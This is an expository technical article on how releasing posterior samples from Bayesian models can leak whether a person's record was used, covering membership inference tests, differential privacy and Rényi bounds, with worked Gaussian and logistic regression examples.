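# Privacy risks of releasing posterior samples from Bayesian models

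## Posterior samples, membership inference and differential privacy

Fitting a Bayesian model to data gives a probability distribution over the model's parameters rather than a single best value. People who fit these models to personal records often publish a random sample from that distribution, and the sample can contain information about the people in the records.

A hospital might fit a model of disease risk to its patients' records and post one randomly drawn set of parameter values for other clinics to use, consisting of a few dozen coefficients and no names. Someone who knows an acquaintance's age, weight and blood results may be able to work out from the coefficients whether the hospital used that person's record. If the hospital trained the model only on people under treatment for the disease, learning that it used the record would reveal that the acquaintance has the disease.

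Early research in genetics showed that aggregates can reveal whose data they include. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected specific people in pooled DNA to which each had contributed less than 0.1%. The follow-up paper *Needles in the Haystack* explains that each person's genotype shifts the pool's gene-variant frequencies very slightly towards their own, and these shifts become detectable when combined over many positions on the genome.

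### Draws from a posterior

Write θ for the parameters and x₁, …, x_N for the records, one per person. The prior p(θ) states how plausible each parameter setting is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of a record x if the parameters are θ. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_N)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

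Each record contributes one factor to the product, so swapping one patient for another changes one factor in the numerator and the integral in the denominator. Any leak about that patient must come through these two changes. A draw, or posterior sample, is one random θ from the posterior. One-posterior sampling (OPS) means releasing a single draw and nothing else computed from the data.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, give the usual reason for releasing a posterior draw instead of a simpler point estimate, which is that a point estimate leaves out the uncertainty about the parameters and can overfit. Several draws together show how precisely the data determine each parameter. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) notes that the exact average over the posterior is intractable in Bayesian neural networks,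 so practitioners average the predictions of several sampled weight settings.

Other uses need the draw itself. *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (Maciazek, 2026) lists Thompson sampling (choosing the next experiment as though one random draw were the truth), checks that compare simulated data with real data, pollution maps, and computations in which several parties exchange draws. A draw can also generate synthetic records. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) highlights this use because one release can then serve any number of users.

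For most models, nobody can compute the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule, and *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) notes that "exact samplers are rare". Practitioners instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that step from one parameter setting to the next so that the distribution of the current state approaches the posterior. They can release the last state of a run, its whole trajectory, or an average over the trajectory. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate releases, each with its own privacy loss.

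The MCMC method that matters most for this subject is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{h_t}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(\theta_t)+\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log p(x_{ti}\mid\theta_t)\Big)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,h_t I)$$

Here h_t is the step size. The first gradient pushes the parameters towards values that the prior favours. The second pushes them towards values that fit a random batch of n records, and the factor N/n scales the batch up to represent the full dataset. With 100 records out of 10,000, the factor is 100. The last term, η_t, is fresh Gaussian noise whose variance in each coordinate equals the step size. Without it, the algorithm would be ordinary stochastic gradient ascent and would move towards a single peak. The gradients are multiplied by half the step size, while the noise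 variance is the full step size. With this ratio, the spread of the states matches the spread of the posterior when the steps are small. If every batch contains all N records, the rule is plain Langevin dynamics.

The random choice of batch adds further noise that is unrelated to the posterior. Its variance is proportional to the square of the step size, while the variance of the injected noise is proportional to the step size itself. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the injected variance by a factor of 100 and the batch variance by a factor of 10,000. Welling and Teh therefore argue that the states approach true posterior draws as the step size goes to zero. Because such small steps explore the posterior slowly, practitioners often stop shrinking them at some low value, and the resulting states are only approximate posterior draws.

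### The membership inference game

Membership inference means using whatever was released to decide whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers study it as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the challenger trains a model on records from some population, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record, may query the model, and must say whether the record came from the training data.

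When the release is a posterior draw, the attacker sees θ itself. In *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013) assume that the attacker also knows the prior and the form of the model, and has unlimited computing power. Only the data and the posterior are hidden from the attacker.

Versions of the game differ in how much the attacker knows about everyone else. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) fixes one target record and adds it to randomly sampled records with probability one half, which gives a separate risk for each person. The attacker in *Why Train More?* (2023) is stronger and also chooses the dataset. A guarantee that holds against this attacker does not depend on guesses about what outsiders know, although few real attackers have every record but one. This attacker's best strategy is to compare how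 probable the draw is under the posteriors with and without the target.

An attack is scored by its true-positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker correctly flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members the attacker flags by mistake. Some papers report the difference between the two, called the advantage. How useful the attack is depends heavily on the false-positive rate. For example, if 1,000 of a town's 100,000 adults are in the hospital's data and an attack correctly flags half of them, a false-positive rate of 5% gives the attacker a list of 500 patients and 4,950 other people, which is close to useless. At a rate of 0.1%, the list has only 99 other people, so most of the names on it are patients.

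Carlini and colleagues argue against relying on average accuracy, because it hides whether an attack can reliably identify a few people. An attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and right half the time about the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%, the same as one that is slightly better than chance for everyone. In their measurements, a simple attack that flags records an image classifier fits well reached 60% accuracy, but its true-positive rate was zero at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates. This seems clearly right for a medical dataset, because reliably exposing a few patients is already a breach.

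### Differential privacy

A failed attack does not show that other attacks would also fail. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers all attacks, including ones nobody has thought of.

Differential privacy starts from neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Under substitution, one person's record replaces another's and the number of records stays the same. Under removal, one record is left out. A substitution amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of pure differential privacy (defined below) with ε = 0.5 under removal gives ε = 1 under substitution.

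The remaining definitions use an example in which the hospital estimates the mean systolic blood pressure of 1,600 patients. It clips every reading to the range 90 to 150, and its model assumes a flat prior and a known standard deviation of 15 for each reading. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on the average clipped reading, with standard deviation 15/√1600 = 0.375. Replacing one patient with another moves the centre by at most 60/1600 = 0.0375, a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, and does not change the standard deviation.

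Privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more probable the released output is under one neighbouring dataset than under the other. Let P and Q be the two posteriors, with centres a tenth of a standard deviation apart:

$$L(\theta)=\log\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}$$

A draw at the centre of P has a loss of only 0.005. A draw three standard deviations from the centre, on the side away from Q, has a loss of 0.305, meaning it is about 1.36 times as probable under P as under Q.

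A release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[\text{output on } D\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{output on } D'\in S]+\delta$$

In the game, let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker says "member". The inequality then bounds the true-positive rate by e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate identifies at most 2.7% of members.

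The guarantee is pure when δ is zero. The blood-pressure draw has no pure guarantee at any ε, because its privacy loss keeps growing the further out the draw lands. A positive δ allows for these large losses because draws that far out are rare. It also allows worse disclosures, since a hospital that published the full record of one randomly chosen patient out of 1,600 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1600. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) therefore repeats the standard advice to keep δ far below one over the number of people; 10⁻⁶ would be small enough here.

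Mironov proposed a version that is better suited to Gaussian-shaped outputs. Rényi differential privacy bounds an exponential average of the privacy loss instead of its maximum:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}\Big[e^{(\alpha-1)L(\theta)}\Big]\le\rho$$

for all neighbouring datasets, in both directions. The order α, a number above one, sets how heavily the average weighs the most revealing outputs. As α grows without limit, the definition turns into pure differential privacy. For two Gaussians of equal width whose centres lie m standard deviations apart, the formula reduces to αm²/2. The blood-pressure draw has m = 0.1 at worst, so its bound is 0.005α, or 0.05 at order 10.

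A Rényi bound converts into the more familiar kind. Mironov proved that a release with bound ρ at order α is also (ε, δ)-differentially private for any δ between 0 and 1, with

$$\varepsilon=\rho+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

The order can be chosen freely, and ε depends heavily on it. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the blood-pressure draw gets ε = 1.59 at order 10 but ε = 0.53 at order 54, which is close to the lowest this formula allows. A tighter conversion, which Maciazek uses, gives ε = 0.44 at order 54. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of both conversions.

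Composition is the rule for adding up privacy loss over several releases from the same data. In the basic version, the values of ε add, and so do the values of δ. Ten independent blood-pressure draws at ε = 0.53 each would total ε = 5.3, which is a very weak guarantee. Rényi bounds at a fixed order also add, and adding them before converting to ε gives a much tighter result. Ten draws have a combined bound of 0.05α, which converts at order 18 to about ε = 1.7. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) describes composing first and converting last as the standard workflow, and points out that the conversion always loses some precision.

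Any computation on a released output that does not use the original data again is called post-processing, and it cannot increase the privacy loss. If the hospital publishes one draw at ε = 0.53 and a clinic uses it to generate a thousand predictions or synthetic patients, ε is still 0.53. This is much of the appeal of releasing a single draw.

### Is the randomness of a draw enough?

Analysts usually achieve differential privacy by calculating how much one record can change a result and then adding noise in proportion. Posterior samples are already random, but the model and the data determine how much they vary, without regard to privacy. The analyst can only check afterwards whether that variation is enough to hide one person's influence.

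In 2013 Mir derived an early (ε, δ) differential privacy guarantee for posterior sampling, mostly for models whose posterior has a closed form. In work first presented at a conference in 2014, Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that Bayesian inference can give private access to data without modification, under certain conditions on the prior. In 2015 Wang and colleagues coined the phrase private "for free" to describe releasing one posterior sample from a model whose log-likelihood stays within fixed bounds, and extended the argument to SGLD.

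Later disagreement has been mostly about those conditions. Zhou and Liu consider the early boundedness assumption often too restrictive and derive guarantees under weaker ones. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) calls the assumptions behind this line of work "very strong".

The blood-pressure example gives some support to each side. As the hospital adds patients, the posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√N, but any one patient's effect on its centre shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. At 6,400 patients, a substitution moves the centre by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the draw has become more private simply because there are more patients. These results depend on the clipping. Without it, a reading of 120 that a nurse mistypes as 1,200 moves the centre of the 1,600-patient posterior by 1.8 standard deviations, and the Rényi bound at order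 10 rises from 0.05 to 16.2.

Widening the posterior does not always prevent leakage. Maciazek studied Gaussian processes, which put a distribution over functions, and found that a posterior sample can leak information about a record even when the sample's overall scale grows without limit, because the record affects both the posterior's centre and the shape of its spread.

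## How one draw reveals whether a record was used

Suppose an attacker holds the released draw θ, one person's record x, and every other record in the training data, written R. The attacker only has to decide whether the hospital fitted its model to R alone or to R and x together. In the second case, the posterior is what one gets by taking the posterior from R as the prior and updating it on the one remaining record:

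$$p(\theta\mid R,x)=\frac{p(\theta\mid R)\,p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid R)},\qquad p(x\mid R)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid R)\,d\theta$$

The denominator p(x | R) is the posterior predictive probability of x, meaning the probability that a model trained on everyone else gives to x after averaging over its posterior. Dividing both sides by p(θ | R) and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(\theta\mid R,x)}{p(\theta\mid R)}=\log p(x\mid\theta)-\log p(x\mid R)$$

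The left side is the privacy loss of the draw. The right side compares the probability of x under the released θ with its probability under a model fitted only to the other records. If the first is higher, that is evidence that the hospital used x. For example, if x has probability 0.10 based on the other records and 0.12 under the released θ, the odds that x was in the data rise by a factor of 1.2. An attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that x was in the data would raise that estimate to about 55%.

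Zhou and Liu split the privacy loss in the same way for any two neighbouring datasets, into a part that depends on θ and a constant. Under substitution, where the alternative to x is some other record x′, the attacker subtracts the same comparison for x′:

$$L(\theta)=\big[\log p(x\mid\theta)-\log p(x\mid R)\big]-\big[\log p(x'\mid\theta)-\log p(x'\mid R)\big]$$

### Why no other test does better

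Any attack on a draw amounts to choosing a set of θ values for which the attacker will answer "member". The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that, for a given false-positive rate, the attacker achieves the highest true-positive rate by answering "member" exactly when the ratio of the draw's probability with the record to its probability without the record exceeds some threshold.

The proof is a swapping argument. Suppose an attacker's set includes a region where the draw lands 2% of the time if x was used and 1% of the time if it was not, and leaves out another region where the figures are 5% and 1%. Swapping the first region for the second leaves the false-positive rate unchanged and raises the true-positive rate by three percentage points. The attacker can keep making such swaps until every region inside the set has a higher ratio than every region outside it, which makes the test a threshold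 on the ratio. More computing power cannot improve on this test, because θ contains no further information about which of the two datasets was used.

According to *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026), Sankararaman and colleagues brought this argument to membership inference in 2009, for exact averages of genetic data. Azize and Basu (2024) state it for a single fixed target and any randomised release in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*. They add that if the target is equally likely to be in the data or not, the attacker is right most often with the threshold at a ratio of one. The advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) then equals the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of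 outputs.

### The score of Sablayrolles and colleagues

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, arrived at the same comparison from the study of attacks on trained classifiers. They assume that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_i)\Big)$$

where ℓ is the model's loss on one record and T is a temperature that sets how random the training is. If the loss is −log p(x | θ), the prior is flat and T = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior. Their score for a record is

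$$s(x,\theta)=\frac{\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)}{T},\qquad \tau(x)=-T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,x)/T}\,p(t\mid R)\,dt$$

Here τ(x) is the typical loss on x for models trained without it. At T = 1, τ(x) equals minus the log posterior predictive probability, so the score is the difference derived above. To turn the score into a probability of membership, the attacker adds the log of the prior odds and applies the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Its slope is at most 1/4, so a score of 0.4 raises the probability by at most 0.1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this limit on the slope in *Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* to turn bounds on the score into bounds on leakage.

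Each record needs its own threshold, because every model fits some records badly. Sablayrolles and colleagues simulated attacks on the mean of 100 Gaussian records in 2,000 dimensions, where the threshold τ(x) grows with the squared distance of x from the population mean. Individual thresholds separated members from non-members better than a common threshold did. A common threshold tends to flag ordinary records as members, because any model fits them well, and to miss unusual members.

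This score depends on θ only through the loss on x. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can query the model's loss does as well as one who can read all its parameters. For an exact posterior draw and a known R, this follows from the identity. When the attacker does not know R, the conclusion is only approximate, because the attacker must weigh each possible R by how well it fits θ, and that fit depends on other features of θ. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, show that the conclusion also fails for models trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, whose parameters do not follow the assumed distribution. The best score for those models also depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss. The distinction makes no difference to a hospital that publishes θ, since the attacker can then compute the loss,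 its gradient and its curvature.

### A Gaussian example with 100 records

Take 100 records, each a single number with known variance 1, and put a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 on their mean. The posterior is

$$\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_{100}\sim\mathcal N\Big(\frac{x_1+\dots+x_{100}}{101},\ \frac1{101}\Big)$$

The prior acts like one extra record at zero, which is why the denominators are 101. Now replace one record x′ with a record x at distance d from it. The sum changes by d, so the posterior mean moves by d/101, while the standard deviation stays at 1/√101, or about 0.0995. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the two means are

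$$m=\frac{d/101}{1/\sqrt{101}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{101}}$$

apart. Let u be the distance from the mean of the posterior without x to the draw, counted in standard deviations and positive in the direction of x. The log-ratio works out as mu − m²/2. It rises steadily with u, so the best test answers "member" when u is large enough.

If the data did not include x, u has a standard Gaussian distribution and exceeds 2.326 in 1% of draws. Including x shifts this distribution so that its mean is m, and u then exceeds 2.326 with probability Φ(m − 2.326), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

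| Distance d | Separation m | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Members caught at 0.1% | Accuracy at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.14% | 52% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9% | 1.8% | 69% |
| 30 | 2.99 | 75% | 46% | 93% |

At d = 1, the attacker does barely better than flagging 1% of people at random. At d = 10, the attacker is right 69% of the time, but only with a threshold that also flags 31% of non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker misses nine out of ten members.

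For example, suppose the other 99 records average zero, x′ is 0, x is 30, and the released draw is 0.25. Leaving out constants that cancel, the log-likelihood of x under this draw is −(29.75)²/2, or about −442.5. The other 99 records predict x with a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1.01, which gives −900/2.02, or about −445.5. The draw fits x poorly, but still about 3 units better than the other records' prediction does. The corresponding difference for x′ is −0.03, so the total privacy loss is 3.04, and the draw is 21 times as probable if the data contained x as it is if they contained x′.

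### Why outliers are exposed

The predictive term is the same for every draw, so a draw can reveal whether x was used only to the extent that log p(x | θ) varies between plausible values of θ. In the Gaussian model, the slope of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ is x − θ, so moving θ by one posterior standard deviation changes the log-likelihood of x by about a tenth of the distance between x and θ. The attacker learns almost nothing about a record one unit away, where the change is 0.1, but for a record 30 units away the change is 3, enough to multiply the odds by 20.

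If the model were right, two records with variance 1 in one dimension would usually be one or two units apart, and a distance of 30 would almost never occur. Such distances come from typing errors, values in the wrong units, or a model that assumes far too little variation between people, so the draw exposes the people the model describes worst.

Typical records are safe only when the model has few parameters for the amount of data. If each record has k independent coordinates with variance 1, and the same model applies to each coordinate, two ordinary records are about √(2k) apart. With 450 coordinates, that distance is 30. The separation formula uses the distance across all coordinates, so the 75% in the table then applies to ordinary people. The hospital that publishes a few dozen coefficients is closer to a case with 10,000 records and 30 coordinates. There, the separation between two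 ordinary records is 0.08, and an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate identifies 1.2% of members.

### How differential privacy caps the attack

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states as a proposition that, by the definition of differential privacy, any membership test's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. When δ is zero, this follows from the likelihood ratio. No draw is more than e^ε times as probable with x as without it, so the same is true of any set of possible draws, including the one that the Neyman–Pearson lemma selects.

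In the Gaussian example, the gap between this cap and the best attack's success rate depends on the distance between the records and the choice of ε and δ. For records a distance of 1 apart, with δ = 10⁻⁶, the smallest valid ε is about 0.4. At a 1% false-positive rate, the cap is then 1.5%, and the best attack achieves 1.3%. For records 10 apart, the same δ requires an ε of about 4.9. The cap then exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing, but the best attack still achieves only 9%. The same pair of posteriors also satisfies the inequality with ε = 1.82 and δ = 0.03, which give a cap of 9.2%, exactly what the best attack achieves. These values describe the pair correctly, but a δ of 0.03 would be unacceptable in a privacy guarantee to patients.

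One (ε, δ) pair therefore only partly describes what an attacker can do. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) instead uses the whole trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members at each false-positive rate. For two Gaussians of equal width, m alone determines this function. A guarantee for the whole release must use the largest d that the data could contain, which is why the blood-pressure example needed clipping.

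Differential privacy also limits the attacker at high true-positive rates. Applying the definition to the draws on which the attacker answers "not a member" gives a second inequality, and the two together limit the advantage:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some releases reach this bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, it is 46 percentage points, compared with 63 for an earlier bound from Erlingsson and colleagues.

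The same inequality gives a lower bound on ε when an attack succeeds. If δ is negligible, an attack that catches 75% of members at a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least log 75, or about 4.3. A weak attack proves much less. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on purchase records with ε = 1 and attacked it by checking whether each record's loss was below average. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attack caught 5.6% of members, compared with a cap of 13.6%. Part of the gap may be due to the attack using the same threshold for every record, and part to the cap having to cover the worst possible dataset.

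### Attackers who do not know the other records

So far the attacker has known every record except the one in question. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) likewise give the attacker in their version of the game the rest of the dataset and a list of candidates for the last record. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe a continuum between this attacker and one who has only prior knowledge about the other records.

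Theorists prefer to assume the stronger attacker, who knows R, because the mathematics is simpler and the resulting guarantee also covers weaker attackers. With R known, there are only two posteriors to compare. An attacker who is unsure about R faces an average over many possible datasets. The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε FPR + δ holds for each of them, so it also holds for the average. A guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance can fail years after the release if another dataset leaks.

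The drawback is that the guarantee may protect against a threat that nobody faces. Cherubin and colleagues make a related complaint that differential privacy in general treats every leak about a record as a violation. In a census, for example, a person's answers are secret, but the fact that they took part is not.

The Gaussian example gives a sense of how much the assumption matters. Suppose the attacker knows that the population has mean 0 and variance 1 but knows none of the other records. The position of the draw now has two sources of randomness, the sampling from the posterior and the unknown sum of the other records. Their variances are almost equal, so the total spread of the draw is about √2 times as large and the separation falls from d/√101 to about d/√201. For a target at distance d from the population mean, the attack at a 1% false-positive rate then catches:

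- 1.2% of members at d = 1, compared with 1.3% for the attacker who knows everything
- 5% at d = 10, compared with 9%
- 42% at d = 30, compared with 75%

Azize and Basu obtained the same factor in a more general setting. They study an attacker who knows only the population and sees the average of n records with many independent attributes. The attack's success depends on a leakage score, which is the target's squared distance from the population mean, measured in standard deviations, divided by n. Adding Gaussian noise with the same variance as the sampling error of the average halves the score. A posterior draw under a flat prior is exactly this noisy average. The randomness of the draw therefore protects people about as much as the attacker's ignorance of the other records does.

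Not knowing the other records hinders an attacker much more when the population varies more than the model assumes. If the model's variance stays at 1 but the population's true standard deviation is 10, a target at distance 30 is only three standard deviations out. An attacker who knows the other records still detects the target's record in 75% of the cases where it was used, at a 1% false-positive rate, because the posterior is as narrow as before. An attacker who knows only the population distribution detects it in about 2%, because other unusual people could easily have moved the draw by the same amount. For a badly specified model like this one, the worst-case analysis greatly overstates the danger from an ordinary outsider.

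The outsider becomes a threat again when records have many attributes. Azize and Basu ran their simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 yes-or-no attributes, where a typical person's leakage score is 5. Their formula implies that an attacker who sees the exact averages identifies 46% of typical members at a 1% false-positive rate. Halving the score to represent a posterior draw lowers this to 23%.

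Gaucher and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, such an attack works against any sufficiently accurate estimate of the mean, whatever algorithm produced it. Their attacker knows the population mean μ and computes the inner product of θ − μ and x − μ, which is large when the error in the released estimate points towards the target. In each coordinate, a posterior draw from n records of variance 1 has a squared error of about 2/n. With that error, their theorem implies that, at any chosen false-positive rate, the attack has a fixed chance of identifying a fixed fraction of the members once the coordinates outnumber the records by a large enough factor. The theorem does not give numerical values for these constants.

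Most of these calculations assume that attributes are independent, but real ones rarely are. Income depends on age and occupation, and an attacker who ignores this counts the same evidence several times. In *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a Bayesian network, a model that specifies which attributes depend on which. The attacker sees the exact averages of a private dataset and considers two explanations for them. Either the dataset consists of the target and n − 1 people drawn at random from the network, or all n people were drawn at random. An exact inference program computes the odds between the two.

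They tested this on standard example networks, using private datasets with fewer records than attributes. They measured each attack by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On a network of cell-signalling proteins, the Bayesian attack scored 0.906, compared with 0.851 for a likelihood-ratio test that assumes independence and 0.824 for an inner-product attack. On a small network of lung diseases, the three attacks scored 0.763, 0.652 and 0.628, respectively. On a third network, based on a survey, modelling the dependence did not improve the attack.

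The attacker did not need to know the network in advance. On the lung-disease network, an attacker who learned its structure and probabilities from 10 public records scored 0.770, no worse than one who had the true network.

These results are for exact averages, so attacks on a posterior draw would do less well. To adapt the method to a draw, the attacker would average the posterior density of θ over the datasets that the network could produce, once with the target included and once without. The 42% in the Gaussian example comes from this kind of calculation, which is easy there because the averaged density is also Gaussian. In most other models, the averaged density has no closed form. Even when the release is an exact average, the exact program of Oakley and colleagues slows sharply as the number of records grows, and they suggest approximate inference for larger datasets.

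## The guarantee for models with bounded likelihoods

Because a draw reveals a record only to the extent that the record's log-likelihood varies with θ, a model that limits this variation for every possible record also limits the privacy loss. Wang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that

$$|\log p(x\mid\theta)|\le B$$

for every record x that could occur and every θ that the model allows. Then one exact draw from the posterior is 4B-differentially private under substitution, with δ equal to zero, whatever the prior.

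### The proof

Let x and x′ be the two versions of the record that changes, and R the records that stay the same. The ratio of the two posterior densities at the released θ splits into two factors:

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid R,x)}{p(\theta\mid R,x')}=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x'\mid\theta)}\times\frac{\int p(x'\mid t)\,p(R\mid t)\,p(t)\,dt}{\int p(x\mid t)\,p(R\mid t)\,p(t)\,dt}$$

The first factor is a ratio of likelihoods. Each likelihood lies between e^(−B) and e^B, so the ratio is at most e^(2B).

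The second factor is the ratio of the normalising constants in Bayes' rule. At every parameter setting t, the likelihood p(x′ | t) is at most e^(2B) times p(x | t). Multiplying both sides by p(R | t)p(t) and integrating over t preserves the inequality, so this factor is also at most e^(2B). The product of the two factors is at most e^(4B), so the privacy loss is at most 4B.

The prior appears only as a weight inside the integrals, so the theorem holds for any prior. The guarantee also does not depend on the number of records in R.

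### A draw as an exponential mechanism

Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general method for choosing an output privately that McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. The analyst gives each possible output r a score u(D, r), which measures how well it suits the dataset D, and then picks an output at random with

$$\Pr[r]\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(D,r)}{2\Delta}\Big)$$

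Here Δ is the most that replacing one record can change any output's score. The choice barely depends on the data when ε is near zero, while the output with the best score is nearly always chosen when ε is large. McSherry and Talwar proved that the choice is ε-differentially private.

Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016) show in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* that posterior sampling is an exponential mechanism whose outputs are parameter settings. The score of θ is the log of its prior probability plus the log-likelihoods of all the records. The posterior is proportional to the exponential of this score, so ε/(2Δ) equals one and ε = 2Δ. Replacing a record changes one term of the score by at most 2B, so Δ is at most 2B and ε is at most 4B.

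Analysts who use the exponential mechanism normally choose ε first and scale the scores to fit. With an ordinary posterior draw, the scale is already fixed, so the analyst has to either accept the ε the model implies or scale down the log-likelihood before sampling (tempering).

### Logistic regression with limited scores

Suppose the hospital uses logistic regression to predict whether a patient has a disease. Each record contains a feature vector z and a diagnosis. The model computes a score s = θ·z and gives the disease a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The hospital scales every feature vector to a length of at most 1 and allows only parameter vectors θ of length at most 3, which keeps the score between −3 and 3.

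The least likely records under this model are a healthy patient with a score of 3 and a sick one with a score of −3. Each has probability 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, and a log-likelihood of −3.05. So B is 3.05, and the theorem gives ε = 12.2. With that ε, a draw could be nearly 200,000 times as probable under one dataset as under its neighbour.

This ε is about twice as large as it needs to be. The theorem allows for log-likelihoods anywhere between −3.05 and 3.05, but a probability cannot exceed one, and here the log-likelihoods run only from −3.05 to −0.05. Multiplying all likelihoods by the same constant does not change the posterior, so the analyst can add 1.55 to every log-likelihood before applying the theorem. The log-likelihoods then lie between −1.5 and 1.5, which reduces ε = 4B to 6.

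Zhou and Liu get the same figure without the shift. They prove that the guarantee holds with ε equal to the width of the interval in which the log-ratio log p(x | θ) − log p(x′ | θ) lies. For two patients with the same features and opposite diagnoses, the log-ratio is s or −s, so it lies between −3 and 3, and ε is 6. Under removal, ε is 3 because only one log-likelihood is involved and its interval has width 3.

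Even with ε = 6, a draw can be up to 403 times as probable under one dataset as under its neighbour. Suppose an attacker knows the whole training set except one patient's diagnosis, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this patient has the disease. The guarantee allows a draw to raise that to 80%. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 40% of members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 99.8%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

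A tighter limit on the score would lower ε, but it would also restrict what the model can express. If η is the lowest probability the model can give to either diagnosis, ε under substitution is 2 log((1 − η)/η). Zhou and Liu calculated the values for 30%, 10% and 1% in a model of categorical answers, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Lowest probability the model can express | ε | Largest ratio between neighbouring posteriors |
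|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 81 |
| 4.7% | 6.0 | 403 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 9,801 |
| 0.1% | 13.8 | 998,001 |

To reach ε = 1, the hospital would have to keep every predicted risk between 38% and 62%, which would make the model of little use for medical predictions.

### More records do not lower this ε

B depends on the model and on which records could occur, but not on how many records there are, so the logistic regression has ε = 6 whether there are 100 patients or 100 million. This differs from the blood-pressure draw, which became more private as the hospital added patients.

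Foulds and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether a better proof could guarantee a lower ε. Their records were yes/no answers, with θ, the probability of a "yes", restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst-case ε for this model is 4.4. A simulated adversary added records one at a time, each time choosing the answer that most increased the resulting dataset's privacy loss. As records accumulated, the loss approached 4.4, so no proof can give a lower pure ε for all large datasets.

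For a flat prior on the same interval, we can work out by hand the largest possible privacy loss between a dataset in which everyone answers "no" and one in which a single person answers "yes". It is 2.2 with one record, 3.7 with 10 and 4.3 with 100. The loss grows because each extra "no" concentrates the posterior more tightly near 0.1, which makes a draw at 0.9 stronger evidence of a "yes".

However, such a draw almost never happens. If all 100 people answered "no", the probability that the draw exceeds even 0.5 is below 10⁻²⁵. Pure differential privacy still counts the loss at θ = 0.9, because it covers every possible output, however improbable.

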